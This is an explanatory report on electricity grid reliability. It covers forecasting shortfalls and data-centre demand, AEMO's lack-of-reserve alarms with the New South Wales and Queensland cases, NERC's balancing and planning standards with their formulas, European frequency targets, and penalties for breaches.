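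Planners can also run stress tests like Tri-State's, in which they don't assign a probability to the event. Such a test might combine the coldest three days on record with low wind and the loss of a major pipeline. NERC's newer standard for transmission planning, TPL-008, requires planners to test the grid against extreme heat and cold events selected from at least 40 years of temperature data.

Such tests do not determine how much protection is worth buying, and a bad result may have little effect. Before the 2021 storm, MISO's case with high demand and low generation showed an area-wide deficit of 5,591 MW. MISO recognised that such conditions could cause difficulties but did not expect a shortage that winter. Texas's 2024 standard goes further by limiting the duration and depth of simulated shortfalls.

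### What later cold spells showed

Operators got through severe cold in January 2024 and January 2025 without generation shortages forcing them to shed load. PJM set a winter demand record in January 2025, well above its peak during Elliott. Texas demand passed 80,000 MW in February 2025, more than the estimated peak of 2021, and ERCOT ordered no cuts. In late January 2026, a winter storm left about a million customers without power across the South, mostly because ice brought down local lines.

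This is encouraging evidence that plants and operators have improved. However, Texas was not as cold for as long as in 2021, and new solar farms and batteries also helped there. A few successful winters cannot show whether the remaining risk is one event in 10 years or one in 30.

Walton (2026) reports in *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* that cold weather operations have improved but that NERC's president still sees "serious reliability risks" in winter. In its assessment for winter 2026–27, NERC also warns of transmission and pipeline constraints in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

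PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of capacity that winter, a record peak of about 147,500 MW and average exports of 3,200 MW. That leaves about 31,700 MW for outages and reserve. If plants failed at the forecast peak on the scale they did during Elliott in December 2022, PJM would be roughly 14,000 MW short before using imports or load management. Its outlook therefore depends on plants performing much better than they did then.

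### Forecasting demand from data centres

Even if planners model the weather and plant failures correctly, demand is a new source of error. NERC expects peak demand to rise 24% over ten years because of new data centres, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from about 132,000 MW in its 2024 long-term assessment to about 224,000 MW in the 2025 assessment.

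In the short term, demand may grow more slowly than forecast because data centres are waiting for grid connections. Utility Dive reports that, in NERC's view, these delays complicate demand forecasting. NERC identified no high-risk region for summer 2026, but Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*, notes that analysts regarded this as a reprieve, with more data centre demand arriving by 2030. If projects are late, this year's forecast will be too high, but the forecast for 2030 may still be right.

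Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (2026) that NERC expected demand to increase in 21 of the 23 areas it assessed for winter 2026–27. FERC found that the US had more generation than a year earlier, but that growing data centre demand left a smaller margin for error in extreme cold, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026).

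Planners have thousands of past wind forecast errors to learn from but little experience of data centre growth on this scale, so they cannot treat the two uncertainties the same way. Developers may also apply for connections in several places before choosing one, so adding up the applications can count the same project more than once.

The projects' opening dates are also correlated. Suppose a region expects ten data centres of 500 MW, each with a 50% chance of opening on time. Average demand would be 2,500 MW. If the projects were independent, the standard deviation would be about 790 MW. If all ten depended on the same investment boom and opened together or not at all, the standard deviation would be 2,500 MW. A planner who assumed independence would then underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about three, much as earlier planners underestimated the risk of power stations failing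 together in cold weather.

In July 2024, a fault on a Virginia transmission line caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost at once. Operators therefore have to prepare for the sudden loss of large customers as well as large power stations. NERC has since issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, requiring companies to address such losses.

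## Turning a forecast into an alarm and an intervention

When a possible shortage is only days away, an operator can still start idle generators, postpone work on power lines and pay large customers to use less, but it is too late to build power stations or insulate them against the cold. The operator has to decide when a forecast is bad enough to justify acting. Australia's operator, AEMO, declares a "lack of reserve" when a region's forecast spare capacity falls below a threshold that it calculates partly from past forecast errors. Companies and consumer groups dispute how cautious the threshold should be, because an alarm can cost millions of dollars even when nobody loses power.

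### From fixed levels to a probability

Before 2018, Australia's rules defined three alarm levels without using probabilities. At level 1, losing its two largest units would leave a region short of power. At level 2, losing only the largest would do so, and at level 3 the region was already short. AEMO asked for a change in August 2017 because the levels didn't include forecast errors, which in extreme weather could be larger than the largest single loss.

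The AEMC's *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* (2017) replaced the three definitions with a single test of whether the probability of load shedding is "more than remote". AEMO must quantify this threshold in a guideline, after public consultation. AEMO had proposed a minimum of two alarm levels, but the AEMC required three because companies already used all three. The AEMC expected more alarms under the new rule but not necessarily more interventions, since better warnings would give companies a chance to respond first.

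### How AEMO sets the threshold

AEMO assesses the risk continually for about a week ahead. For each region and half-hour, it publishes the expected reserve and the thresholds for levels 1 and 2. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) describes the calculation:

1. AEMO forecasts the region's excess supply. On the mainland, this is the available capacity of conventional plant and batteries, plus expected wind and solar output, plus what neighbouring regions could send, minus demand.
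2. It estimates how far the actual excess could fall below the forecast. A model trained on past errors takes account of the lead time, the forecast temperature, sunshine, and wind and solar output, the current mix of coal, gas and hydro power, and the date and time. For the next 24 hours, it also uses the current error in the demand forecast.
3. It takes the 95% quantile of the error. This number of megawatts is the forecast uncertainty measure.

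AEMO then compares the forecast reserve with three thresholds:

| Level | AEMO forecasts this level when reserve is |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below the uncertainty measure or the two largest credible losses combined, whichever is larger |
| 2 | Below the uncertainty measure or the largest credible loss, whichever is larger |
| 3 | Zero or less |

Suppose that for 6 p.m. tomorrow a region expects 8,500 MW from conventional plant and batteries, 1,300 MW from wind and solar, and up to 1,000 MW from its neighbours. Demand is forecast to be 10,000 MW, which leaves a reserve of 800 MW. The largest credible loss is 700 MW, and the two largest together total 1,300 MW. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 550 MW, the uncertainty measure is about 900 MW.

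The level 2 threshold is therefore 900 MW, and AEMO declares a forecast level 2. The chance that errors use up the 800 MW is about 7%. Under the old rules, AEMO would have declared only level 1, because the region could survive its largest single loss.

By the next afternoon, the forecast's standard deviation has fallen to 400 MW. The uncertainty measure is now about 660 MW, which is less than the largest loss, so the largest loss sets the threshold at 700 MW. The forecast reserve is still 800 MW, but AEMO downgrades the alarm to level 1 because the chance of a shortage has fallen to about 2%.

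AEMO takes the larger of the two figures. Adding them would partly count breakdowns twice, because the record of past errors includes plants that became unavailable after the forecast. When the uncertainty measure is larger than the two biggest losses combined, levels 1 and 2 have the same threshold, and a region can go straight from no alarm to level 2.

AEMO sets the uncertainty measure to zero beyond 72 hours, even though forecasts that far ahead are less accurate. In the example, a forecast reserve of 800 MW four days ahead would trigger only level 1. A day later, the same forecast could trigger level 2 because the evening would then be within 72 hours.

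### What each level triggers

When AEMO declares any of the three levels, its main duty is to inform the market. The notice encourages generators to offer spare capacity and customers to use less. If the response is too small, AEMO can intervene after a level 2 or level 3 forecast by ordering plants to run, cancelling planned work on the network or calling on emergency reserves, with load shedding as the last resort.

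The emergency reserves are generators and customers outside the normal market that AEMO pays to produce more or use less. AEMO's *Reliability and Emergency Reserve Trader (RERT) Quarterly Report Q4 2024* (2025) reports that well over 2,000 MW is potentially available at short notice across the market. These providers charge nothing until AEMO asks them to prepare or respond.

AEMO waits until the last moment it can still intervene, to give the market as much time as possible to solve the problem. It can wait until a shortage begins to call on resources that respond within 30 minutes. Others, such as factories that need several hours to shut down safely, have to start preparing in advance, and AEMO must pay them even if the shortage never comes.

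### An expensive afternoon in New South Wales

During a heatwave in New South Wales in November 2024, AEMO carried out every step of the procedure except load shedding. It had forecast level 2 and level 3 conditions for 27 November up to five days ahead.

| Time on 27 November | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:30 a.m. | AEMO forecast level 3 from 3:30 to 5 p.m., with up to 84 MW of load shedding, and level 2 before and after. For the early afternoon it expected 82 MW of reserve against a requirement of 820 MW |
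| About 10:30 a.m. | AEMO signed 18 contracts for 605 MW of emergency reserve, almost half of it from an aluminium smelter |
| 11:30 a.m. | AEMO cancelled the level 3 forecast but began preparing 184 MW of emergency reserve |
| 3:30 p.m. | The state reached an actual level 2, with 412 MW of reserve against a requirement of 685 MW |
| 3:45 to 4:45 p.m. | AEMO used 65 MW of emergency reserve |
| 4:45 p.m. | AEMO cancelled the level 2 alarm |

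AEMO did not have to shed any load. Demand peaked below the forecast because the weather changed, some customers cut their use and the emergency reserve helped. The intervention cost A$3.55 million, of which A$2.5 million went on preparing reserves and A$1 million on using them. Electricity retailers and other wholesale buyers paid for it. The preparation cost came to A$1.81 per MWh of the state's consumption that week.

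AEMO calculated the total cost at A$56,359 for each MWh delivered, which is more than the state's value of lost load, A$49,380 per MWh. That comparison is a poor test of an emergency reserve, because the less the reserve is needed, the more each MWh costs. AEMO also noted that customer demand worth at least A$13.5 million was at risk, which is the value of the 273 MW gap between the required and available reserve for one hour. This overstates the benefit, because customers would have lost that supply only if the largest credible loss had happened during that hour. If the chance of that was 1%, the expected loss was A$135,000.

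The intervention is easier to defend if judged by the morning's forecast, which showed load shedding even without another breakdown. But AEMO had withdrawn that part of the forecast by the time it began paying for preparation.

### A missed alarm in Queensland

The opposite mistake happened in Queensland on 22 January 2024, when demand passed 11,000 MW for the first time and beat the previous record by 8.6%. WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events*, an article by a market analyst, summarises research on that day by Lee and Lane (2025). At 2:26 p.m. AEMO forecast level 2 for the evening, with a reserve requirement of 631 MW. It downgraded the alarm to level 1 at 4 p.m., just before thick cloud reached Brisbane and rooftop solar output began falling by more than 1,500 MW an hour.

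AEMO's demand forecasts for that afternoon were up to 750 MW too low even an hour ahead, an error larger than the reserve requirement. By 6:30 p.m. spare generation had fallen to 425 MW. AEMO had not begun negotiating for emergency reserves, and by the time the cloud arrived it was probably too late to start. According to WattClarity, AEMO can start the short-notice process only if it forecasts a level 2 or 3 lack of reserve at least three hours ahead.

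Two reductions in demand helped Queensland avoid formal load shedding. A local programme cut air-conditioning demand by up to 280 MW, and faults on local networks cut off power to more than 40,000 properties.

Actual level 2 conditions have continued to occur. WattClarity's *Actual lack of reserve level 2 on Friday 19th December 2025* (2025) reports one in New South Wales that day and links to others in New South Wales and Queensland in January 2025.

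### How AEMO justifies 95%

AEMO sets the 95% level by judgement rather than by formula. Under the guideline, it must choose a level that it reasonably expects to balance the risk that a forecasting error will stop it from acting and customers will lose power against the risk of raising unnecessary alarms. It must review the level at least once a year, publish the result and give reasons if it makes no change. It must consult the public before changing the level. Under the guideline, the level should also fall as the lead time grows, where appropriate, but AEMO uses 95% in every region for the whole 72 hours.

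At this level, most alarms triggered by forecast uncertainty will look false afterwards. When the forecast reserve exactly equals the uncertainty measure, a well-calibrated model implies a 5% chance of a shortage, so about 19 out of 20 such alarms would not be followed by one. Counting false alarms is also misleading because a generator may start in response to an alarm and prevent the shortage. A coverage test, like those in California, would be a better check.

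### The request for 50%

In 2024, Shell Energy (a retailer), the Clean Energy Council (which represents renewable energy companies) and the EUAA (which represents large users) asked AEMO to lower the level to 50%. According to AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), they argued that 95% was too conservative and caused false alarms, which could lead AEMO to pay for emergency reserves unnecessarily. They also wanted the level to match other market forecasts, which use 50% and give equal weight to errors in either direction.

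AEMO kept the 95% level without addressing the merits of the argument. It said the consultation was meant to deal quickly with a software risk, and promised to reconsider the level as part of a larger project to replace its short-term forecasting system.

At a 50% level, the uncertainty measure would have almost no effect. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the 50% quantile is zero, so the level 2 threshold is the largest credible loss, as it was before 2018. In the example, the threshold would fall from 900 MW to 700 MW, and the chance of a shortage at the threshold would double from 5% to 10%. A 90% level would give the same threshold, because the uncertainty measure would then also be about 700 MW. In practice, the 50% quantile might be slightly above zero at longer lead times, because AEMO has found a slight tendency to forecast too little demand. The measure would then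 correct this bias but make no allowance for uncertainty.

Giving false alarms and missed shortfalls equal weight makes sense when they do equal harm. The Justice and Equity Centre's *ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026), a submission on behalf of household consumers, recognises that false alarms lead to unnecessary payments, while missed shortfalls lead to power cuts. It still objects to the substantial cost of level 2 alarms that prove unnecessary, and asks AEMO to make its settings as close to "risk-neutral" as possible.

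A risk-neutral level for New South Wales would be roughly 34%, not 50%. AEMO expected the contracted reserves there to cost A$16,844 per MWh if it used them all, about 34% of the value of lost load. If AEMO had to pay that cost whether or not it needed the reserves, they would be worth buying whenever the chance of needing them was above 34%. The figure is rough because AEMO can save money by stopping early and some power cuts cost customers far more than the average.

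The calculation applies to spending on reserves, whereas issuing a notice costs very little. AEMO could therefore keep triggering an alarm at a 5% chance and require a higher probability before paying anyone to prepare. Lowering the confidence level to 50% would save money on some evenings but could delay the level 2 forecast that AEMO needs before it can contract short-notice reserves.

It also would not have prevented the expense in New South Wales. The 82 MW of reserve forecast that morning was far below the largest credible loss, which was 685 MW in the afternoon, and a level 3 forecast does not depend on the confidence level. Only a better central forecast would have helped, and the Justice and Equity Centre wants that too.

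### Replacing the model

The first guideline took effect in February 2018 and used a Bayesian belief network, which stores the probabilities of errors of different sizes under different conditions and uses them to calculate the distribution of errors for the conditions expected on a particular evening. AEMO retrained the network that June with data up to the end of March, according to its *NEM Lack of Reserve Framework Quarterly Reports*. A second version of the guideline followed in December 2018 and changed the definition of excess supply, the model's inputs and the confidence levels.

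In June 2024 AEMO replaced the network with quantile regression, a family of methods that California also uses. It did so mainly because the old model ran on an outside supplier's software, while AEMO could run the new one on its own systems. AEMO retrains the model every quarter, typically on five years of data, about ten times California's 180 days.

AEMO also added the date and time to the inputs. This lowered the average uncertainty measure at night relative to the day, when solar output is hard to predict. The midday average is higher in summer than in winter. AEMO reported that the change slightly improved the results and brought them closer to the old model's. This similarity is reassuring for companies used to the old model's alarms, but it is not evidence that 95% of errors fall below the measure.

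### Limits on the model and on the alarm

AEMO caps the uncertainty measure so that a computer fault cannot produce an absurdly high threshold. In New South Wales, the cap rises from 759 MW for forecasts half an hour ahead to 2,652 MW for forecasts two days ahead. The minimum is zero, so a faulty model could still understate the uncertainty. Even then, the level 2 threshold would never fall below the largest credible loss.

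A second set of limits controls how fast the measure can change from one run of the model to the next. For the next six hours in New South Wales, it can fall by up to 142 MW per run but rise by only 19 MW. The limits for Queensland are 90 MW and 12 MW. Such limits prevent sudden false alarms, but they also stop a sound model from reacting quickly when conditions worsen. In Queensland, six successive runs could raise the measure by at most 72 MW, too little to matter on an afternoon like that of 22 January 2024.

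AEMO can revise these limits whenever it considers this necessary, but it must publish the new figures and notify the market. Changing the confidence level requires a consultation, although a tight cap can lower the threshold just as effectively.

AEMO may also decide not to declare an alarm when reserve is below the threshold. The guideline gives two examples: a forecast that is clearly wrong because of a software or modelling fault, and a brief shortfall that normal dispatch will resolve. AEMO must then publish a notice explaining why it has not declared one. It must also report every quarter on how the alarms are working.

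### The guideline for 2027

AEMO finished consulting on the next guideline on 17 July 2026 and aims to bring it into force on 31 March 2027 (AEMO, 2026). It planned to start running the new forecasting system alongside the old one in November 2026.

In a workshop for the project, AEMO divided the uncertainty into three parts: demand, wind and solar output, and conventional plant, which it grouped by fuel. This should make it easier to see why a threshold is high on a particular evening. But AEMO will have to avoid the mistake California's operator made in September 2022, when it added the extreme values together.

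AEMO published an initial back-casting report with its draft in April, testing the method on past conditions. Such a test can compare confidence levels by counting how often errors exceeded the uncertainty measure and how many extra alarms each level would have produced. It cannot show how generators and customers would have responded to those alarms, so it will measure the model's accuracy better than the harm from false alarms.

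## Writing limits that can be checked against measurements

One evening's outcome cannot show whether a forecast probability was right. Binding rules therefore mostly limit quantities that meters record, such as frequency and power flows, and let operators choose their own forecasts.

Performance limits are checked against an operator's recorded data, unlike planning standards, which are checked by calculation. North America has both, under similar names. BAL-502 is a planning standard, while BAL-001 and BAL-002 set performance limits.

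### A binding duty to do a study

BAL-502 applies in the territory of ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that work under NERC. When FERC approved the standard in 2011, this territory covered all or part of 14 states and the District of Columbia. Planners there, including PJM, must calculate each year the reserve margin that would limit the region to one day of shortfall in ten years. They must also document the demand and resources they expect.

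They do not have to obtain the capacity. A comparison of drafts by ReliabilityFirst (2008) shows that an early version of the standard went further, requiring that the loss of load expectation "shall not exceed one occurrence in ten years". The approved version requires only the analysis, and FERC's approval order, *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), confirms that nobody has to act on the results. Planners can therefore comply while documenting a severe shortage, but they must do the study even if they have plenty of power stations.

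The Federal Power Act left FERC little choice. It allows NERC to write mandatory reliability standards, but these cannot require anyone to build power stations or lines. It also bars NERC and FERC from enforcing standards for adequacy, which is largely a matter for the states.

Ohio's utility commission and the national association of state regulators still objected. They saw the standard as a capacity requirement presented as a planning tool, and Ohio argued that nobody would plan by one criterion and buy capacity by another. FERC replied that states could use the results as they wished and add considerations such as cost. States can still legally choose a cheaper, less reliable grid, though Ohio had a point, because the political pressure created by an officially documented shortage may be hard to ignore.

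The current version, BAL-502-RF-03, took effect in January 2018, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Regional Standard BAL-502-RF-03 up for five-year review* (2023).

### Measuring one area's share of an imbalance

To enforce a limit on balancing, a regulator has to know who caused an imbalance. This is simple in Texas and Quebec, which each have a single operator and their own frequency. The eastern and western grids each contain many operating areas that share one frequency, so a low frequency reading doesn't show which area is short of power.

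Area control error (ACE) is the measured imbalance for which one area is responsible at a given moment. Leaving out small corrections, such as the one for meter error, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10*B* × Δ*F*

Δ*F* is the actual frequency minus the scheduled frequency, which is normally 60 Hz. *B* is the area's frequency bias, which determines how much extra power the area should supply when frequency falls. Engineers write *B* as a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. A negative ACE means the area is generating too little.

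NERC gives the example of an area that is scheduled to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW. Its frequency bias is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The area is importing 10 MW more than scheduled, but 5 MW of that is the correct response to the slightly high frequency. Its area control error (ACE) is therefore −5 MW.

The bias term prevents an area from cutting generation that its neighbours need. Suppose a power station fails elsewhere and frequency falls by 0.05 Hz. In an area with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, governors automatically raise exports by 50 MW. The bias term offsets this increase, so the ACE is zero and the extra power keeps flowing. Without the term, the area's control system would treat the 50 MW as a surplus and cut generation.

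NERC also regulates how areas take these measurements. They must calculate their ACE at least every six seconds. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* requires their frequency meters to be accurate to 0.001 Hz and available for 99.95% of the year, which allows about four hours of downtime.

### Sharing out a frequency target

NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001) sets a target, *ε* (epsilon), for frequency variation on each grid. To compare a year's frequency with the target, one squares each minute's average frequency error, averages the squares and takes the square root. The target is 0.018 Hz for the eastern grid, 0.021 Hz for Quebec, 0.0228 Hz for the western grid and 0.030 Hz for Texas.

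Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1) divides this target among the areas. One area's unscheduled export is another's unscheduled import, so these cancel when the ACEs of all areas are added together. Only the bias terms remain:

sum of all ACEs = −10 × (sum of all biases) × Δ*F*

Multiplying both sides by Δ*F* and rearranging gives:

Δ*F*² = sum of (each ACE × Δ*F*) ÷ (−10 × sum of all biases)

The squared frequency error is now a sum with one term for each area. The grid meets its target if the average of this sum over the year is no more than *ε*². Each area receives a share of *ε*² in proportion to its bias, so its own requirement is:

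average of [ACE ÷ (−10*B*) × Δ*F*] ≤ *ε*²

If every area meets this condition, the whole grid meets the target. NERC converts the result into a score:

CPS1 = 100% × (2 − average ÷ *ε*²)

An area that uses exactly its share scores 100%. A minute in which either the ACE or the frequency error is zero scores 200%.

Suppose an eastern area with a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz is 50 MW short, so its ACE is −50 MW. Its score depends on what the frequency is doing:

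| | Frequency 0.02 Hz low | Frequency 0.02 Hz high |
|---|---|---|
| ACE ÷ (−10*B*) | −0.05 Hz | −0.05 Hz |
| Multiplied by Δ*F* | 0.001 Hz² | −0.001 Hz² |
| Divided by *ε*² (0.000324 Hz²) | 3.09 | −3.09 |
| Score for the minute | −109% | 509% |

The same shortage makes low frequency worse but helps correct high frequency. The area must average at least 100% over the previous 12 months and check this every month, so a single score of −109% is not a violation. An area that scored −109% for 32% of the year and was perfectly balanced for the rest would just pass.

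NERC based the target on past performance, not on a calculation of blackout risk. When CPS1 replaced older criteria in 1997, NERC's operating committee wanted frequency variation to be no greater than before. On the eastern grid, the typical error averaged over ten minutes was 0.0057 Hz. Engineers multiplied this by the square root of ten, which assumes that errors are random from one minute to the next, and got a target of 0.018 Hz for one-minute averages. The actual one-minute figure was about 0.010 Hz. NERC explains that a target of 0.010 Hz would have put half the eastern areas in breach on the first day. With the looser target, a typical area would score around 160%.

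### The limit on 30 consecutive minutes

A serious imbalance that lasts an hour can have little effect on a yearly average, so BAL-001 also has a short-term limit. The rule that this limit replaced required an area's average ACE to stay within a fixed number of megawatts in at least 90% of the ten-minute periods in a month.

NERC describes several faults in that rule. It ignored frequency, so an area could have to correct an imbalance that was helping the grid. An area could also be 500 MW short for five minutes and 500 MW over for the next five, yet average zero. In the remaining 10% of periods, about 72 hours a month, the size of the imbalance did not matter.

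The new limit tightens as frequency moves away from its scheduled value:

largest permitted ACE = −10*B* × (3*ε*)² ÷ Δ*F*

It applies only to imbalances that make the frequency error worse. For the eastern area in the example, the limits when frequency is low are:

| Frequency below schedule | Largest permitted shortage |
|---|---|
| 0.010 Hz | 292 MW |
| 0.020 Hz | 146 MW |
| 0.054 Hz | 54 MW |
| 0.100 Hz | 29 MW |

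(The low-frequency limits tabulated in NERC's 2021 guide are a third smaller than its own formula gives, apparently by mistake.)

An area breaches the rule if it exceeds the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. A minute exactly at the limit scores −700% under CPS1, so the two requirements use the same measure over very different periods. With frequency 0.02 Hz low, the 50 MW shortage in the earlier example could continue indefinitely without breaching the 30-minute rule, although it would severely lower the area's yearly score.

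Because the rule counts only consecutive minutes, an area could exceed its limit for 29 minutes, return within it for one minute and start again without breaking the rule. The count also restarts if more than half of a minute's frequency data are missing or invalid. CPS1 partly makes up for this, because repeatedly exceeding the limit lowers the yearly score, but it also excludes minutes with too little valid data.

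### What the field trial showed

NERC tested the new limit for years before FERC approved it. FERC's approval order, *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015), gives two counts of the participants on the eastern and western grids, 45 from an earlier NERC filing and 38 from the trial report. Fewer than a fifth of the eastern areas took part, but an association of electricity companies said about two-thirds of the eastern grid had operated under the limit. Both figures could be right if the participants were mostly large areas.

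NERC concluded that the limit led operators to correct imbalances that harmed frequency. On the eastern grid, operators needed fewer of the corrections they make when average frequency drifts from 60 Hz. These results support the new rule, but areas volunteered for the trial and other practices changed during it. NERC attributes the later reduction in frequency swings partly to better tools for identifying the areas responsible.

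The trial did not settle whether the new rule would overload power lines. When frequency is almost exactly 60 Hz, the formula permits a very large imbalance, because a surplus elsewhere must be cancelling it out. The surplus power still has to travel to the area with the shortage, and it may flow over lines that other companies have paid to use. The old fixed limit had helped to restrain such flows.

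Powerex, an electricity trading company, warned that areas could deliberately rely on their neighbours for power. The scoring makes this plausible because, if frequency is high as often as it is low, an area that is always 50 MW short scores 509% as often as −109%, averaging 200%.

FERC found no evidence that areas had done this during the trial and called Powerex's claims largely speculative. The western grid's staff thought Powerex had greatly overestimated the extra flows. But the trial had not ruled out a connection between large imbalances and unscheduled flows, so FERC ordered NERC to study two years of operation on both grids, over NERC's objection that this was a poor use of resources. FERC was right to insist, since a trial that measures frequency well may miss harm to particular lines. NERC submitted its study on 1 October 2018, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's notice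 *NERC Submits Informational Filing Regarding Reliability Standard BAL-001-2* (2018).

FERC also rejected a wind company's request for 60 minutes instead of 30, which would have given areas more time to buy replacement power. The trial team had chosen 30 minutes partly because operators also have 30 minutes to correct a dangerous overload on a critical line.

### Recovering from a large loss

Thirty minutes is a long time after a big power station fails, so BAL-002 sets a 15-minute deadline for recovering from a large sudden loss. By then, the area must return its ACE to zero, or to its value before the loss if the area was already short. NERC (2018) describes the purpose as recovering from a failure by using reserves to replace the lost power.

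The area then has 90 minutes to restore its reserve for the next failure. If an area in balance loses a 900 MW unit at 6 p.m., it must be back in balance by 6:15 and have its reserve ready again by 7:45. A second failure during this time resets the recovery period. If an emergency keeps an area from meeting the 15-minute deadline, the area must notify the regional coordinator and provide a recovery plan with a target time, a requirement that FERC (2018) approved.

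BAL-002 checks both how much reserve an operator holds and how well that reserve works. If an operator lists 900 MW of reserve but the plants respond too slowly, the ACE record will show it. But the recovery requirement covers losses only up to the largest single loss the area must prepare for. It is an N-1 rule, so it may not cover several failures at once.

NERC examined these exceptions and found no sign that they were putting reliability at risk, according to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Informational Filing Related to BAL-002-2* (2020).

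### Europe's frequency targets

European law sets a default target for grid frequency to be outside a standard range for no more than 15,000 minutes a year, or 2.9% of the time. The range is 0.05 Hz either side of 50 Hz on the Continental grid, 0.1 Hz on the Nordic grid and 0.2 Hz in Ireland. Nordic operators have adopted a stricter target of 10,000 minutes, according to *Frequency quality analysis 2025* by Fingrid, Finland's grid operator.

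Under the European measure, a minute 0.06 Hz from the target frequency counts the same as one 0.3 Hz away. On a grid with a single operator, CPS1 squares the frequency error, so the minute 0.3 Hz away would count 25 times as much. The European measure is easier to explain but less sensitive to severe deviations.

Continental and Nordic operators also have targets for their own areas, based on the European equivalent of ACE averaged over 15 minutes. This average should be outside a first range less than 30% of the time and outside a wider second range less than 5% of the time. The ranges grow with the square root of each area's containment reserve obligation, so an area with four times the obligation gets ranges twice as wide. This scaling is reasonable if imbalances are largely independent, because independent errors partly cancel as an area grows. CPS1 has the same square-root property when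 areas' errors are independent.

The legal duty is weaker than in North America. Under the European Commission's regulation, operators must "endeavour to comply" with these measurement-based targets and check at least once a year whether they have met them. Missing a target mainly obliges them to assess whether the problem is likely to continue, analyse the causes if it is, and develop measures to meet the target in future.

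That happened in 2023, when the Continental grid exceeded 15,000 minutes. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes this to long periods of high frequency, especially from March to May, with Bulgaria and France the largest contributors. The figure was about 11,000 in 2021 and 2022, just below the limit in 2024, and 13,922 in 2025. ENTSO-E warns operators not to treat the area targets as permission to hold or use less reserve, because each operator should keep its imbalance as small as possible. Any fixed limit creates this temptation, since an area comfortably within it can save money by performing slightly worse.

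### Strengths and blind spots

Performance limits avoid most of the statistical difficulty of testing forecasts. A year provides 525,600 minutes of data, so a regulator can judge an area's balancing without waiting decades for a few rare events. Areas must keep the data for the current year and the previous three. They can calculate how they are performing against the limits as they operate and correct a problem before it becomes a breach.

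Operators can also choose how to meet the limits. One area might improve its wind forecasts, while another buys batteries or holds more gas-fired reserve. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether 95% or 99% is the right confidence level, or whether quantile regression is better than a histogram. An area with poor forecasts can still comply if it pays for enough reserve to cover the errors.

But a good average does not always mean good control. NERC describes an area that sells 100 MW for an hour but delivers 200 MW for the first half hour and nothing for the second. If frequency fluctuates normally, this helps frequency half the time and harms it the other half, so the area's CPS1 score is about 160%, the same as for an area that delivers steadily. CPS1 also uses only one-minute averages and works less well when many areas err together, for example when large trades begin or end.

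Rare disasters barely affect the yearly score. During the Texas emergency of February 2021, frequency fell from its normal 60 Hz to about 59.3 Hz. Even five minutes at that level would have lowered ERCOT's 12-month score by only about half a percentage point. The days of load shedding that followed would have barely lowered it, as long as the cuts kept frequency close to 60 Hz. The score measures whether supply matches the demand still connected, so an operator can restore balance by disconnecting customers. Similarly, the Continental grid met its target by a wider margin in 2025 than in either of the previous two years, even though Spain and Portugal suffered a complete blackout that April.

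For the same reason, operators can meet these limits while adequacy gets worse. If power stations close and demand grows, frequency may look normal until the first evening when too little generating capacity is available. A BAL-502 study could reveal the problem years earlier, in time to build more capacity, but federal law leaves the decision to build to the states and the companies they regulate.

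## Deciding who answers for a breach

When records show a breach, someone has to decide who pays and how much. Regulators can fine a company that breaks a legal duty. Markets charge companies that deliver less than they sold, whether or not anyone was careless. After a large blackout, a public inquiry looks for the causes and sometimes leads to penalties. Power station owners are easier to hold accountable in these ways than grid operators, and planners whose models turn out to be wrong are hardly ever held accountable.

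### From voluntary rules to fines

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where power lines sagged into trees while a software fault kept the control room's alarms from working. The companies involved had broken several of NERC's rules, but those rules were voluntary. The official inquiry's first recommendation was to make them binding. Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

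Each requirement names the type of organisation that must meet it, and NERC keeps a register of companies by function. For example, BAL-001 applies to the organisations that balance an area, while the cold weather standard applies to the owners and operators of power stations. A company that is not on the register has no duties under the standards. Many wind and solar farms smaller than about 75 MW were therefore exempt until NERC lowered the registration threshold to about 20 MW and required the owners to register by May 2026.

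NERC grades violations on two scales. The risk factor reflects how much harm a breach of that requirement could do to the grid, and the severity level reflects how far the company fell short. For the two limits in BAL-001, the severity levels are:

| Severity | Yearly balancing score (CPS1) | Consecutive minutes beyond the short-term limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% to just under 100% | 31–45 |
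| Moderate | 90% to just under 95% | 46–60 |
| High | 85% to just under 90% | 61–75 |
| Severe | Below 85% | More than 75 |

NERC's regional bodies audit balancing areas at least once every three years. They also make spot checks, and companies report many violations themselves. A minor violation that the company has already fixed usually ends without a fine. For a serious one, the regional body proposes a penalty or negotiates a settlement, and FERC can review the result. By law, the penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to correct it.

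The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to CustomsMobile's *Civil penalties, as adjusted (Rule 1602)*, a copy of the federal regulation. A single violation lasting 30 days could in theory cost $47.5 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller. Certrec, a compliance consultancy, lists a $40,000 penalty against the city utility of Lansing, Michigan, for a violation involving equipment ratings, found in an audit. These ratings determine how much power a line or transformer may carry. Another Certrec list includes $42,000 for a cooperative that didn't follow its own method when rating one piece of equipment, and $1.8 million for six violations by Exelon companies.

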